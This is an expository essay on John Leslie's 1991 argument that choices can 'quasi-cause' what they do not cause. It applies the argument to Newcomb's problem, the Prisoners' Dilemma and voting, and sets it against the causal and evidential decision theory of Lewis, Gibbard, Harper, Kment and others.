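# John Leslie's Quasi-Causation Argument for One-Boxing in Newcomb's Problem

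## Newcomb's problem and the dispute Leslie entered

In 1991 the philosopher John Leslie argued that people can guarantee facts they do not cause, including facts about the past. He applied this to voting, moral responsibility and, above all, Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice that had by then divided philosophers for more than twenty years. Leslie, a Canadian, is now an emeritus professor at Guelph in Ontario. Closer To Truth's *John Leslie* lists among his books *Universes* and *The End of the World*, a study of human extinction.

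Leslie's *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991) sets up the puzzle with a person facing two boxes, a transparent one holding a thousand dollars and an opaque one holding either a million dollars or nothing. The person may open only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and keeps the contents of whatever is opened. A predictor, whom Leslie names Professor Laplace, has already forecast the choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he predicted one-boxing and left it empty if he predicted two-boxing.

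Leslie's chooser has unusually good grounds for trusting the professor. He has made this choice twenty thousand times before, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. Each time he found a note in the opaque box, and the professor had predicted correctly.

The chooser can therefore end up with one of four sums:

| | Professor predicted one-boxing | Professor predicted two-boxing |
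|---|---|---|
| Chooser one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Two ways to value the choice

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act given which one can expect the best outcome, whether or not the act causes it. Suppose the professor's reliability, the probability that his prediction matches the choice, is 99%. Then a person who one-boxes can be 99% confident of finding the million, and a person who two-boxes can be 99% confident of finding nothing beside the visible thousand. Weighting each sum by its probability gives the figures in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002):

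- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

By this rule the choice is not close.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. The professor filled the opaque box, or left it empty, before the person chose. Nothing the person does now can put money in or take it out, so CDT uses the same probability for the million whichever act it is evaluating. Call that probability *p*:

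- One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of *p*. The professor's 99% record still bears on *p*. Someone almost certain to one-box should think the million is very probably there, and would compare roughly $990,000 for one-boxing with $991,000 for two-boxing. Someone almost certain to two-box would compare roughly $10,000 with $11,000.

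The dominance argument supports CDT's verdict without using probabilities. In each column of the table, the lower figure is $1,000 more than the upper one, so the person does better by taking both boxes whatever the professor predicted. The general principle is that an act is best if it does better whatever the other party has done or will do.

Stated that simply, the dominance argument would also justify bad decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also if he is going to fail, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat the result as fixed when studying changes his chance of passing. A dominance argument is sound only when the act and the circumstances are independent of each other.

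In Newcomb's problem, the choice and the prediction are causally independent, because the choice has no effect on what the professor did. But they are strongly dependent probabilistically, because each choice is excellent evidence of a matching prediction. A causal theorist thinks that a dominance argument needs only causal independence, while an evidential theorist thinks that it also needs probabilistic independence. Most of the literature, including Leslie's paper, concerns this disagreement in one form or another.

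### The debate before 1991

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 paper. Nozick presented it as a case in which two respectable principles, dominance and maximizing expected utility, lead to opposite choices. He had tried it on many friends and students. In a remark that appears in Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem*, he wrote that almost everyone found the answer obvious, but that they "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", with large numbers thinking the other half were being silly. Nozick himself favored taking both boxes. He described the situation as offering only "the illusion of influence", a phrase to which Leslie later objected.

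The non-causal theory that Nozick set against dominance was standard at the time; the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had worked it out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Two-boxers therefore needed a replacement. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker sketched one in a 1972 letter to his colleague David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). They held that a person weighing an act should ask what would happen if he performed it, and they expressed this using counterfactuals, statements of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen". In Newcomb's problem the relevant counterfactual is "if I were to take one box, the million would be there". Because the act has no influence on the prediction, this statement is exactly as probable as the million's being there, and so is the corresponding statement about taking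 both boxes. With these probabilities, two-boxing has the higher expected utility.

Gibbard and Harper also argued that EDT measures how welcome the news of an act would be. One-boxing is very good news about the contents of the opaque box, but the person choosing wants money, which good news does not produce.

Lewis published his own version in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), arguing that Newcomb's problem and similar cases show that the usual non-causal theory sometimes gives wrong answers. His method was to list every hypothesis about how the things a person cares about depend causally on what the person does, then average the results, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. In Newcomb's problem, this gives the same recommendation as Gibbard and Harper's counterfactuals.

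The causal theories drew much of their appeal from less exotic examples. In one such example, a medical condition causes both an illness and a liking for some harmless pleasure. This common cause makes the pleasure and the illness go together, although neither causes the other. Indulging is therefore evidence of the illness. On a simple application of EDT, one should abstain, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent the illness. Many people who are drawn to one-boxing are not at all drawn to abstaining here, and any defender of one-boxing has to explain the difference.

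One-boxers were a minority in print, but not an eccentric one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Terence Horgan, whose *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 1981, and Paul Horwich, who discussed the subject in a 1987 book. The main point in their favor was that people who one-box get a million, while those who two-box get a thousand.

Lewis defended the causal theorists against this in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the predictor had reserved it for the irrational, and by the time two-boxers chose, it was not there to take. A causal theorist can agree that becoming a one-boxer well beforehand would be profitable, since the predictor would notice. But it does not follow that one-boxing is sensible once the predictor has set up the boxes.

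Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must at least concede that a good enough predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. He reluctantly concluded that they need not. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million only for people who make whichever choice EDT condemns. Once people believe him, they can expect a million given that choice, so EDT recommends it and the announced policy contradicts itself. An evidential theorist therefore can never foresee a large enough reward for a choice and still regard the choice as irrational. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, called the result a standoff, which suggests that comparing the winnings was never going to persuade anybody who did not already lean toward one box.

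Leslie found a wider range of opinion in his day than these two camps. He reported that many people thought one-boxing rational if the professor was certain to be right, but switched to two-boxing if there was the slightest chance of error. Others would still one-box if the professor were wrong 15% of the time. The first position is hard to defend on either theory. CDT recommends two-boxing even when the professor is certain to be right, because taking both boxes still adds the thousand. Under EDT, a tiny chance of error only slightly lowers the expected value of one-boxing, so it gives no reason to switch.

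Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem, and many share Leslie's conclusion that one should take only one box. David Bourget and David Chalmers included the problem in their 2020 PhilPapers Survey. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39.0% of the 1,071 respondents who answered accepted or leaned toward two boxes and 31.2% accepted or leaned toward one, with most of the rest undecided or giving some other answer. The other 714 of the 1,785 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. One-boxing is much less popular among decision theorists. Of the 48 who answered, 73% favored two boxes and 21% favored one.

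### Lewis's replicas

Leslie did not take his materials from the one-boxers. He took them from Lewis, and specifically from a six-page article about a different puzzle.

In the Prisoners' Dilemma, two people who cannot communicate must each decide whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, retold the story with boxes. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, which Lewis calls "ratting", and each receives a million if and only if the other does not take the thousand. The possible winnings are the same as in the table above, with the partner's decision replacing the professor's prediction.

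To show that this is more than a resemblance, Lewis had to show that a partner's decision can take the place of the prediction. He first argued that the prediction could come during or after the choice, provided that the choice has no effect on it. Nor does anybody have to form a belief about what the chooser will do, since a computer could send a pulse to a machine that loads the money with no one watching. The problem requires only that some process takes place whose outcome *could* justify a prediction, and that the million depends on that outcome.

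Leslie starts from two claims, the first of which is Lewis's claim that simulation is the potentially predictive process "par excellence". To find out whether someone will take the thousand, one could make a replica of the person, put it in a replica of the predicament, and watch what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom copy in flesh and blood. It might also be a pattern of bits in a computer or an arrangement of beads on an abacus, as long as its states correspond systematically to those of the original.

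The second claim applies the idea to ordinary situations. Lewis calculated that EDT and CDT conflict even when the predictive process does only slightly better than chance. A poor replica is therefore enough, and the easiest to find is another person in the same predicament, such as a fellow prisoner. Each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem in which the other serves as the simulation, so Lewis described the Prisoners' Dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side. He added that such dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life", which makes it harder to dismiss Newcomb's problem as a fantasy about impossible predictors.

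Lewis still favored taking both boxes. He held that taking the thousand is rational "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be", and that ratting is rational however alike the partners are and however sure they may be of deciding alike. His reason in both cases was that the person who takes the thousand ends up a thousand richer than if he had left it, because taking it does not affect whether he gets the million.

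Leslie accepted Lewis's point that the professor could predict a choice by using a replica of the chooser, but he rejected the claim that the opaque box would hold the same amount regardless of the choice. He complained that Lewis would not bow to the "overwhelming force of some of his own points". Suppose the professor makes his forecasts as Lewis recommends, by running a fast computer model of the chooser and the boxes, and leaves the real opaque box empty if the model opens its transparent box. If the model is accurate, then when the real chooser reaches for the real thousand, the model has already reached for the model thousand and the professor has left out the million. On Leslie's view, it is therefore wrong to say that the chooser would have got the same million, or the same nothing, either way.

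Lewis could have answered with a point from *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, where he wrote that two-boxers rely on ordinary counterfactuals and ignore "back-tracking" ones. A backtracking counterfactual is a claim about what would have been different earlier if someone had acted differently now, and "if I had left the thousand, the model would have left it too" looks like a clear instance. Two-boxers hold the past fixed when they ask what an act would achieve, and the model's behavior is in the past, like the professor's. Lewis had described the replicas himself and still favored taking the thousand.

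So the story of the computer model does not refute Lewis by itself. Leslie also needs a reason to think that a replica's behavior, even in the past, depends on the present choice in a way that should guide that choice. He calls this dependence quasi-causation, meaning that a person ensures that a replica behaves as they do, without causing it to. His argument for it begins with two people throwing stones at birds.

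## How a choice can ensure what it does not cause

In a story Leslie tells in the first person, a traveler crossing a plain comes to what looks like a gigantic mirror. He pushes a hand against it and feels flesh instead of glass. He concludes that the universe must be symmetric and that the flesh belongs to his double, a perfect replica except that left and right are reversed. He also concludes that the universe must be deterministic, so that its past and its laws leave only one way for it to continue, because he can see no other way the double could have moved exactly as he did. Leslie sees no conflict between determinism and freedom, and his traveler is glad that no quantum randomness interferes with his decisions.

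The traveler throws a stone and kills a bird. At the same moment, in the other half of the universe, the double throws a stone and kills a second bird.

### Causing, learning and ensuring

Leslie thinks the traveler throws only one stone, and the double's hand throws the other. The two halves do interact, since the traveler can see his double and bump into him painfully, but neither man's act causes the other's. If the traveler sees a snake sneaking up on the double, he runs because he fears the snake that must be sneaking up on him, not the one he sees. The double runs because of his own fear.

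The traveler has done more than gain evidence about the double. If he still thought the surface was a mirror, he would throw his stone without learning anything about a second bird, and the second bird would still die. Someone who understands the symmetry can be confident that the double will throw, but Leslie's point is that there is also a fact that this confidence is about.

Leslie says that the traveler *ensures* the second throw, meaning that if the traveler were to throw, the double would throw. He calls this relation quasi-causation and holds that it is "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done". On his view, anyone who wants a bird killed in the far half of the universe need only throw a stone in the near half.

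Unlike causation, quasi-causation is reciprocal. The traveler and the double each quasi-cause the other to throw. A quasi-caused act also has ordinary causes. The double's throw has a complete causal history in his own nerves and muscles, and Leslie sees no difficulty in infinitely many replicas quasi-causing it as well.

This reciprocity is a reason for caution, though. If each throw ensures the other, neither has priority, and the pair looks exactly like two acts that are merely perfectly correlated. Whatever makes ensuring more than correlation must therefore come from the conditional.

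### From the double to the professor's computer

Professor Laplace's twenty thousand correct predictions need an explanation. One possibility is backwards causation, in which taking both boxes now causes the professor to have predicted it earlier. That would dissolve the puzzle, because the decision to take both boxes would have caused the opaque box to be left empty beforehand. Leslie thinks backwards causation is too strange to accept. He supposes instead that the universe is deterministic and that the professor relies on his fast computer model of the chooser and the boxes.

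His argument for one-boxing then has two steps. Opening the transparent box quasi-causes the model to have opened its copy of that box, and the professor, having seen the model do so, causes the opaque box to be empty. The first step, which Leslie calls backwards quasi-causation, runs backwards in time but involves no causation. The second is ordinary forwards causation, which nobody disputes. Because quasi-causation is reciprocal, Leslie also accepts that the model's earlier choice quasi-causes the chooser's later one.

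Leslie thinks quasi-causation avoids the usual difficulties about affecting the past. One such difficulty is that the past may no longer exist, in which case nothing could reach it to change it. Quasi-causation does not have to reach the past, because the model's own earlier states caused its choice and the chooser's later act has no causal influence on it. The model and the chooser develop alike because they are built alike, even though the model runs earlier.

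Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, tells a similar story in which the predictor is a collection of beings far smaller than the player. In a deterministic universe, these beings observe the particles in the player's body accurately enough to calculate the choice. Schmidt argues that the player's choice influences what the predictor did in the past. Leslie also recommends one-boxing, but without claiming any such influence, which is an advantage if the first step of his argument holds up.

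### Would the double still match?

Leslie says that the double "could not fail to" throw, granted that he really is a double. This is true, since a true double must do whatever the traveler does, but it does not show that he would still be a true double if the traveler acted otherwise. Similarly, two clocks that agree must show the same time, but if someone moved the hands of one, the other's hands might stay where they were, and the clocks would no longer agree.

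To settle the matter one needs a theory of what would have happened. The most influential comes from Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*. On his account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the possible worlds that are most similar to the actual one among those where A happens. For ordinary purposes, he ranks the things that count toward similarity:

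1. avoiding big, widespread and varied violations of the laws of nature;
2. making the region that matches the actual world perfectly as large as possible;
3. avoiding even small, local violations of law.

Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. Lewis's example is President Nixon pressing the nuclear button. In a deterministic world, Nixon could have pressed it only if the laws had failed somewhere or the whole past had been different. Lewis keeps the past as it was and supposes a small failure of law, in which a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain shortly before he presses the button. Everything then proceeds lawfully to a holocaust.

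If neither man on the plain throws, this ranking determines what would have happened if the traveler had. In one candidate world, a few extra neurons fire in the traveler's brain and he throws, while the double stands still. In another, matching neurons fire in both brains and both men throw. The first world needs one small violation of law instead of two. It also preserves more of the actual world, because the double's surroundings stay exactly as they were until light or something else from the traveler's side reaches them. A world with no violation would have to differ from the actual one throughout its past. The first world is therefore the closest, so Leslie's conditional is false.

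The answer may change if symmetry is itself a law of nature. The halves of the lopsided world would then differ in a throw, a dead bird, and everything that either of these affected, and each difference would break the law again. That looks like the widespread violation that Lewis ranks as the worst. Two matching violations, one in each brain, would be less serious, so both men would throw and Leslie's conditional would be true. This is not certain, because Lewis did not design his ranking for such a law, and someone could count the whole mismatch as a single simple exception.

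Leslie does not say which kind of symmetry he means, but his reasoning suggests that no law requires it. He infers determinism from the double's perfect match. If a law required the two halves to match, they would match even in a universe full of chance events, and he would not need to infer determinism. The inference makes better sense if the universe began symmetric and has stayed so because its laws are deterministic.

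In any case, a law of symmetry would not help with the professor, because no law of nature ties a computer in his office to the person choosing between boxes. Even if one did, the cases would differ in timing, since the double throws at the same time as the traveler, whereas the model ran before the choice. A world where the model matched a different choice would differ from the actual world from the model's run onward, and Lewis's ranking instead favors a world with a single local mismatch at the time of the choice. The story of the double is therefore more favorable to Leslie than Newcomb's problem, to which he wants to apply it.

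Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues for the conditional in another way. He claims that a predictor whom the chooser trusts must be right in nearly all nearby possible worlds, including the nearest ones where the chooser acts differently. It would follow that "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" is true, and that Gibbard and Harper's own formula recommends one-boxing. Dorst defends the premise by asking how a chooser could trust the predictor in the actual world while believing that the predictor often errs in nearby ones.

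A two-boxer can reply that trust depends on the worlds the chooser might actually be in, where no stray neurons violate the laws of nature. Lewis's conditionals depend on worlds where such a violation occurs after the prediction has been made. A predictor can be right in every world of the first group but wrong in every world of the second. Dorst acknowledges in a note that he assumes the two groups largely overlap.

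### Conditionals that revise the past

Lewis accepted that people sometimes let the past vary when they consider what would have happened. In an example he borrowed, Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he were to ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepted both lines of thought, each in its own context. He regarded the second, which is called backtracking, as a special reading that people adopt when somebody argues for it and drop soon afterward.

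Read this way, Leslie's conditional is true. The double has always matched the traveler, so if the traveler were to throw, things would have to have been different on both sides, and the double would throw too. The same goes for the model. Horgan argued that Newcomb's problem is one of the contexts that require the backtracking reading. An October 2025 blog post by thiagovscoelho traces how Horgan developed the case. Its central idea is "act-independent knowledge". When the predictor is perfect, the chooser knows, before having any idea what the choice will be, that it will match the prediction. Winning $1,001,000 and winning nothing are both mismatches, so the chooser can disregard them, which leaves $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

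The blog post rejects this. It argues that to know a choice will match a prediction, someone must either know both or know of a mechanism that links them, and that a strong enough mechanism would leave the chooser nothing to decide. The objection does not seem to apply to Leslie's version, because the professor's model works by going through the same deliberation as the chooser, so the mechanism includes the deciding.

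Horgan's argument has a different weakness, which he recognized. He argued that because the chooser has no power to falsify the prediction, the only results within the chooser's power are $1,000,000 with one box and $1,000 with two. But a two-boxer can also argue from power. If the million is there, the chooser has the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and if it is not, $1,000 or nothing. Either way, taking both boxes gets the larger amount. Horgan eventually concluded that the problem is a deep conflict between two principles of practical rationality, and that he could not show one-boxing to be the only rational choice.

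Ordinary English does not settle which reading is right. *Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether English speakers must interpret conditionals about the predictor without backtracking. Gallow, who is on the causal side, largely agrees about the language in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. Suppose someone has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and left with a thousand dollars. Gallow thinks many people can hear it as true that this person would have had the million if they had taken one box, and also as true that they would have had nothing. He says causal decision theory needs the second reading, which holds fixed everything the choice does not causally influence.

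So the causal theorist can accept Leslie's conditional and deny that it matters. According to Carlson's *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* (1998), John Martin Fischer took this position, arguing that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking conditionals and keep the dominance argument. Carlson thought the argument ingenious but unsuccessful.

In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara retells an example of Frank Jackson's that shows why the causal theorist's position is attractive. Fred stands on the edge of a tall roof with no net below, then steps down without jumping. One friend says that Fred would have died if he had jumped. Another replies that Fred is not suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived if he had jumped. The reply is true on a backtracking reading, but it would be a terrible reason for Fred to jump.

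A one-boxer can rightly point out that Fred knows there is no net, while the chooser does not know what the opaque box contains. But the example still shows that a backtracking conditional can be true without being a good guide to action, so Leslie has to explain why his conditional should guide the chooser.

### Does throwing get the distant bird killed?

Leslie argues that if someone wants a bird dead and throwing a stone guarantees that it dies, causation could offer nothing more. He grants Nozick that the chooser has no real influence over the professor, but says the chooser does have real quasi-influence. This can still be useful, just as a fake diamond can be useful without being a diamond.

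Suppose the traveler has a sore arm, cares nothing about the near bird, and badly wants the far one dead. Everyone agrees that if he throws, he will find the far bird dead, and that if he does not, he will find it alive. A causal theorist can accept this and still advise him to rest his arm, because throwing hurts and he has no influence over whether the double throws. To say that throwing *gets* the bird killed is to claim that the bird's death depends on the throw in the way that matters for choice, which the causal theorist denies. As a reply to the causal theorist, Leslie's answer therefore assumes what is in dispute.

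The example still has some value because nobody on the plain is rewarding anybody. In Newcomb's problem, Lewis could say that the predictor had set out to reward irrational people. He could not say that here, and not throwing still seems an odd policy for a person who wants the far bird dead and knows that it dies whenever he throws. Leslie did not claim more than this. He wrote that the subject needs vivid stories about idealized cases, to get people's intuitions working properly, more than it needs new words.

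### Which conditionals should guide choice

Recent work on bets devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed has made causal theorists less comfortable about holding the past fixed in a deterministic universe. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* presents one in which a person certain of determinism must either raise an arm or not. Both acts are bets on the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, guarantees that the arm stays down.

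| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

A person who raises the arm makes the proposition certain to be false and loses a dollar, while a person who keeps it down wins a dollar. But the proposition is about the past and the laws, so on Lewis's reading its truth does not vary with the act. If its probability is *p*, raising the arm is worth 11*p* − 1 dollars and keeping it down is worth 11*p* − 10. On the causal theory, the person should therefore raise the arm, because doing so is worth nine dollars more, even though anyone who raises it is certain to lose a dollar.

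The bet has the same structure as Leslie's story, in that two of the four results in the table look attractive or alarming but cannot occur. McNamara quotes Adam Elga's view that the causal argument is as good here as in Newcomb's problem, so that people sympathetic to causal decision theory are under pressure to accept the losing bet. McNamara thinks the cases differ. He still endorses two-boxing and attributes the difficulty to a rigid theory of conditionals, proposing that which facts people hold fixed depends partly on which question is salient. This is a plausible account of how people talk. But if the salient question on the plain is whether the two men match, such a rule would seem to make Leslie's conditional true, and what the traveler ought to do should not depend on what people are discussing.

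Some causal theorists are not looking for a new account of conditionals. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, argue that deterministic cases leave the counterfactual model of deliberation intact. As Kment summarizes their proposal, a person should ignore any result that the act could bring about only by breaking the laws of nature.

Brian Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) might seem to support Leslie. It argues that people should evaluate an act by what would likely happen if they performed it, and that this differs from, and improves on, asking what the act would cause. In one of Hedden's cases, which Gallow discusses, someone wants a window broken and a rock is already flying toward it. If this person also throws a rock, it will deflect the first and break the window itself. The throw would cause the breakage, but it would be wasted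 effort because the window breaks either way. Hedden takes this to show that conditionals matter rather than causes. Gallow replies that causal decision theory was always about influence, meaning whether the choice makes a difference to the result, and that its founders all accepted versions stated in conditionals.

In Hedden's case, the second rock causes the breakage without making a difference, whereas in Leslie's, the traveler's throw is supposed to make a difference without causing anything. But Hedden relies on standard conditionals, which hold the past fixed, so his theory still favors two-boxing. Gallow's conditionals exclude quasi-causation by definition, because they hold fixed whatever the choice does not causally influence. This clarifies what causal decision theory is but gives Leslie no reason to adopt it.

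Kment proposes that a person making a decision should hold fixed all the facts that the decision does not causally affect, including the laws, and evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with them. On the plain, those facts include the universe's symmetric beginning and the laws that preserve its symmetry, which together guarantee that the traveler and his double act alike. The traveler should therefore never consider a situation in which he throws and the double does not, and if he wants the far bird dead, he should throw. This supports Leslie's advice without appealing to quasi-causation, and does so even if Leslie's conditional is false on Lewis's reading. Kment likewise recommends one-boxing when the past and the laws guarantee that the predictor is right, since one-boxing then yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000.

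His support depends, however, on whether the chooser believes that facts beyond his influence determine his choice. Suppose that the predictor is 99% reliable and that the chooser thinks the million is as likely to be there as not. If the chooser is certain that such facts determine his choice, Kment's theory gives the same expected values as evidential decision theory, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. If he is certain that they only make one choice 99.99% probable, it gives $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two. Critics find such a large jump implausible. Kment replies that it follows from evaluating each act on the assumption that the act is possible. If the past determines the choice, the assumption that one-boxing is possible implies that the chooser will one-box, which is strong evidence that the million is there. If the past leaves both choices open, the same assumption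 provides no evidence about the box's contents.

Even if that reply succeeds, it helps Leslie only where determinism is certain. He wanted the lesson of the double to apply also to crude models and ordinary people, in a world he accepted may well not be deterministic.

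## Imperfect replicas, prisoners and voters

To carry his argument beyond perfect doubles, Leslie has Professor Laplace organize a Prisoners' Dilemma. The prisoner sits opposite a computer that models him and his surroundings so well that its screen looks like a mirror. He has two buttons in front of him, CONFESS and DON'T, and so does the replica on the screen. The two choices together determine how many minutes of freedom he gets:

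| | Replica pushes DON'T | Replica pushes CONFESS |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner pushes DON'T | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Prisoner pushes CONFESS | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

These are the sums from Newcomb's problem with minutes in place of dollars. A million minutes is nearly two years, and a thousand is less than seventeen hours.

The prisoner tests the replica before choosing. He bites his tongue and waves his arms anticlockwise, and the replica does the same. While pretending to blow his nose, he suddenly shoots a hand toward CONFESS, and the replica's hand shoots forward at the same instant. This convinces him that the replica is virtually sure to do whatever he does. Leslie thinks the sensible thing is then to push DON'T.

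The dominance argument favors CONFESS, which earns a thousand minutes more whatever the replica does. Leslie first answers that it would be wrong to act on the tiny chance that the replica will fail to match. But the causal theorist's argument doesn't depend on a mismatch. If the replica confesses too, a prisoner who confesses gets a thousand minutes, and he would have had none if he had not confessed.

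Leslie's better answer is that the dominance argument treats linked choices as if they were unconnected. He replaces the computer with an actor who watches the prisoner and tries to imitate him. The table stays the same, and CONFESS still has the larger figure in each column. But pushing CONFESS would now very probably get the actor to push it too, so a prisoner who went by the table would be making a bad mistake and could expect a long time in prison.

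A causal theorist can agree about the actor but object that the replica is different, because the prisoner's choice influences what the actor does, whereas the replica pushes its button because of its own program. Leslie replies that quasi-causation guarantees results just as well as causation. He also presumes that nobody who had watched a replica copy them for hours would push CONFESS on the ground that the connection was not causal, though Lewis, for one, would have done so.

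The example of the actor shows that a payoff table alone cannot justify confessing, because the same table fits a case where confessing is foolish. But it leaves open which kind of connection makes the dominance argument fail, which causal and evidential theorists already disagree about.

### How good a replica has to be

Leslie admits that a replica this accurate would be extremely hard to produce. The computer would have to model the prisoner's surroundings in great detail, since trivial stimuli could affect an attempt to choose at random. Examining his brain closely enough would probably mean destroying it with X-rays, and quantum mechanics limits how exactly anyone can know both the positions and the momenta of its particles. Small errors would also grow quickly, just as a spectator's gravity soon alters the paths of billiard balls on a frictionless table. The argument therefore has little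 practical use unless it also works for much less accurate replicas.

Lewis had already worked out how poor a replica could be. Let *M* stand for the million, *T* for the thousand and *q* for the replica's reliability, and suppose that *q* is the same whichever button the prisoner pushes. Given each choice, he can expect the following number of minutes:

- DON'T: *qM*
- CONFESS: *qT* + (1 − *q*)(*M* + *T*) = *T* + (1 − *q*)*M*

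DON'T has the higher expectation when *qM* is greater than *T* + (1 − *q*)*M*. Collecting the terms in *M* gives (2*q* − 1)*M* > *T*, and therefore:

*q* > (1 + *T*/*M*)/2

Here *T*/*M* is 0.001, so the threshold is 0.5005.

| Reliability | Expected minutes from DON'T | Expected minutes from CONFESS |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 50.05% | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| 51% | 510,000 | 491,000 |
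| 60% | 600,000 | 401,000 |
| 92% | 920,000 | 81,000 |

Leslie uses 92% for a computer with random voltage irregularities. The 60% figure comes from Nozick, who presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were no more accurate than that. Leslie replied that this was "definitely untrue of me". He would push DON'T even opposite an actor who made mistakes 49% of the time.

If the replica's reliability differs between the two buttons, Lewis's formula uses the average of the two. Averaging guards against misleading records. A broken computer that always pushes DON'T matches every prisoner who pushes DON'T and no prisoner who confesses. Its average is 50%, just under the threshold, so even an evidential theorist facing it should confess.

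Leslie sees no significant difference between a computer that errs 8% of the time because of its electricity supply and one that errs 8% of the time because its model is crude. The expected values are the same if the probabilities are. But voltage irregularities cause errors at random, regardless of the prisoner, while a crude model may fail more often with unusual people, perhaps including people who think hard about replicas. A crude model's 92% success rate over many prisoners could therefore be much higher or lower than its chance of being right about a particular one.

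The formula shows when a correlation would be large enough to matter to an evidential theorist, but it doesn't show that the correlation should matter. Under CDT, CONFESS is better by a thousand minutes at every level of reliability.

Leslie then considers a dilemma in which confessing brings a bonus of only one minute. If confessing adds that minute whatever the other prisoner does, *T*/*M* is 0.000001 and the threshold falls to 0.5000005. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect matching, this threshold is a correlation of one in a million. Critics had called replicas science fiction, and Leslie replies that it would be science fiction to declare that no correlation this small could exist.

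He is probably right, but such correlations matter less than he suggests. The advantage of DON'T is the correlation multiplied by *M*, minus *T*. A correlation ten times the threshold therefore gives DON'T an advantage of nine minutes, when the prisoner expects about half a million either way. The correlation would also be hard to confirm, since detecting one at the threshold would take on the order of a trillion pairs of prisoners.

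The same arithmetic counts against people who would one-box only with a perfect predictor. Going from 99% to 100% adds 20,000 to the advantage of one-boxing, the same as any other percentage point. Ahmed's *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) argues that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference, and that this view reflects a well-documented cognitive illusion. He probably means the certainty effect, people's tendency to give a certain result more weight than its probability warrants, which he also discusses in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). The article is one of five works that PhilArchive lists as citing Leslie's paper, and the book also cites Leslie.

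### Voting

Leslie's main real-life example is voting, which is hard to justify by its effect on the result. Dowding's *Is it Rational to Vote?* (2005) gives the usual calculation, in which voting is worthwhile only if *pB* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that one vote decides the election, *B* is the benefit of winning and *C* is the cost of voting. For US presidential elections, Dowding cites estimates of *p* of around one in ten million. In a large electorate, a person may be more likely to die on the way to the polls than to decide the result.

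Leslie imagines that the universe is deterministic and that all his fellow Democrats are exactly like him in everything that influences voting. If he votes, they all vote, and if he stays in bed, none of them votes. Staying in bed would then cause the loss of one vote but ensure the loss of tens of millions. Real Democrats differ from one another, so his voting may ensure only a slight tendency to vote in each of them. He thinks this could still supply "by far the weightiest reason for voting", because a slight tendency adds up across millions of people.

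An invented example shows how. Suppose that each of a million allies is 0.0001 more likely to vote if a certain person votes than if that person does not. For each of a million opponents, the difference is 0.00005. Given that this person votes, one should expect:

- 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 extra votes from allies
- 1,000,000 × 0.00005 = 50 extra votes from opponents

The net gain is 50 votes, in addition to the person's own. For an evidential theorist, this would raise a one-in-ten-million chance of affecting the result to about one in 200,000. For a causal theorist, the chance would stay the same, because the person's voting causes none of the extra votes.

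The example includes opponents because Leslie conceded that his struggling out of bed could quasi-cause Republicans to do the same. He still expected his party to gain on balance, because Democrats would resemble him more closely. That is plausible for political opinions, but less so for whatever gets people to vote. Dowding reports that rain reduces turnout only among people with a weak sense of civic duty, and that turnout rises when elections take place on weekends. Both parties have members with a sense of civic duty and members with free time. If a dutiful Democrat happened to resemble Republicans more closely in these respects, the net figure would be negative, and by Leslie's reasoning the Democrat should stay home.

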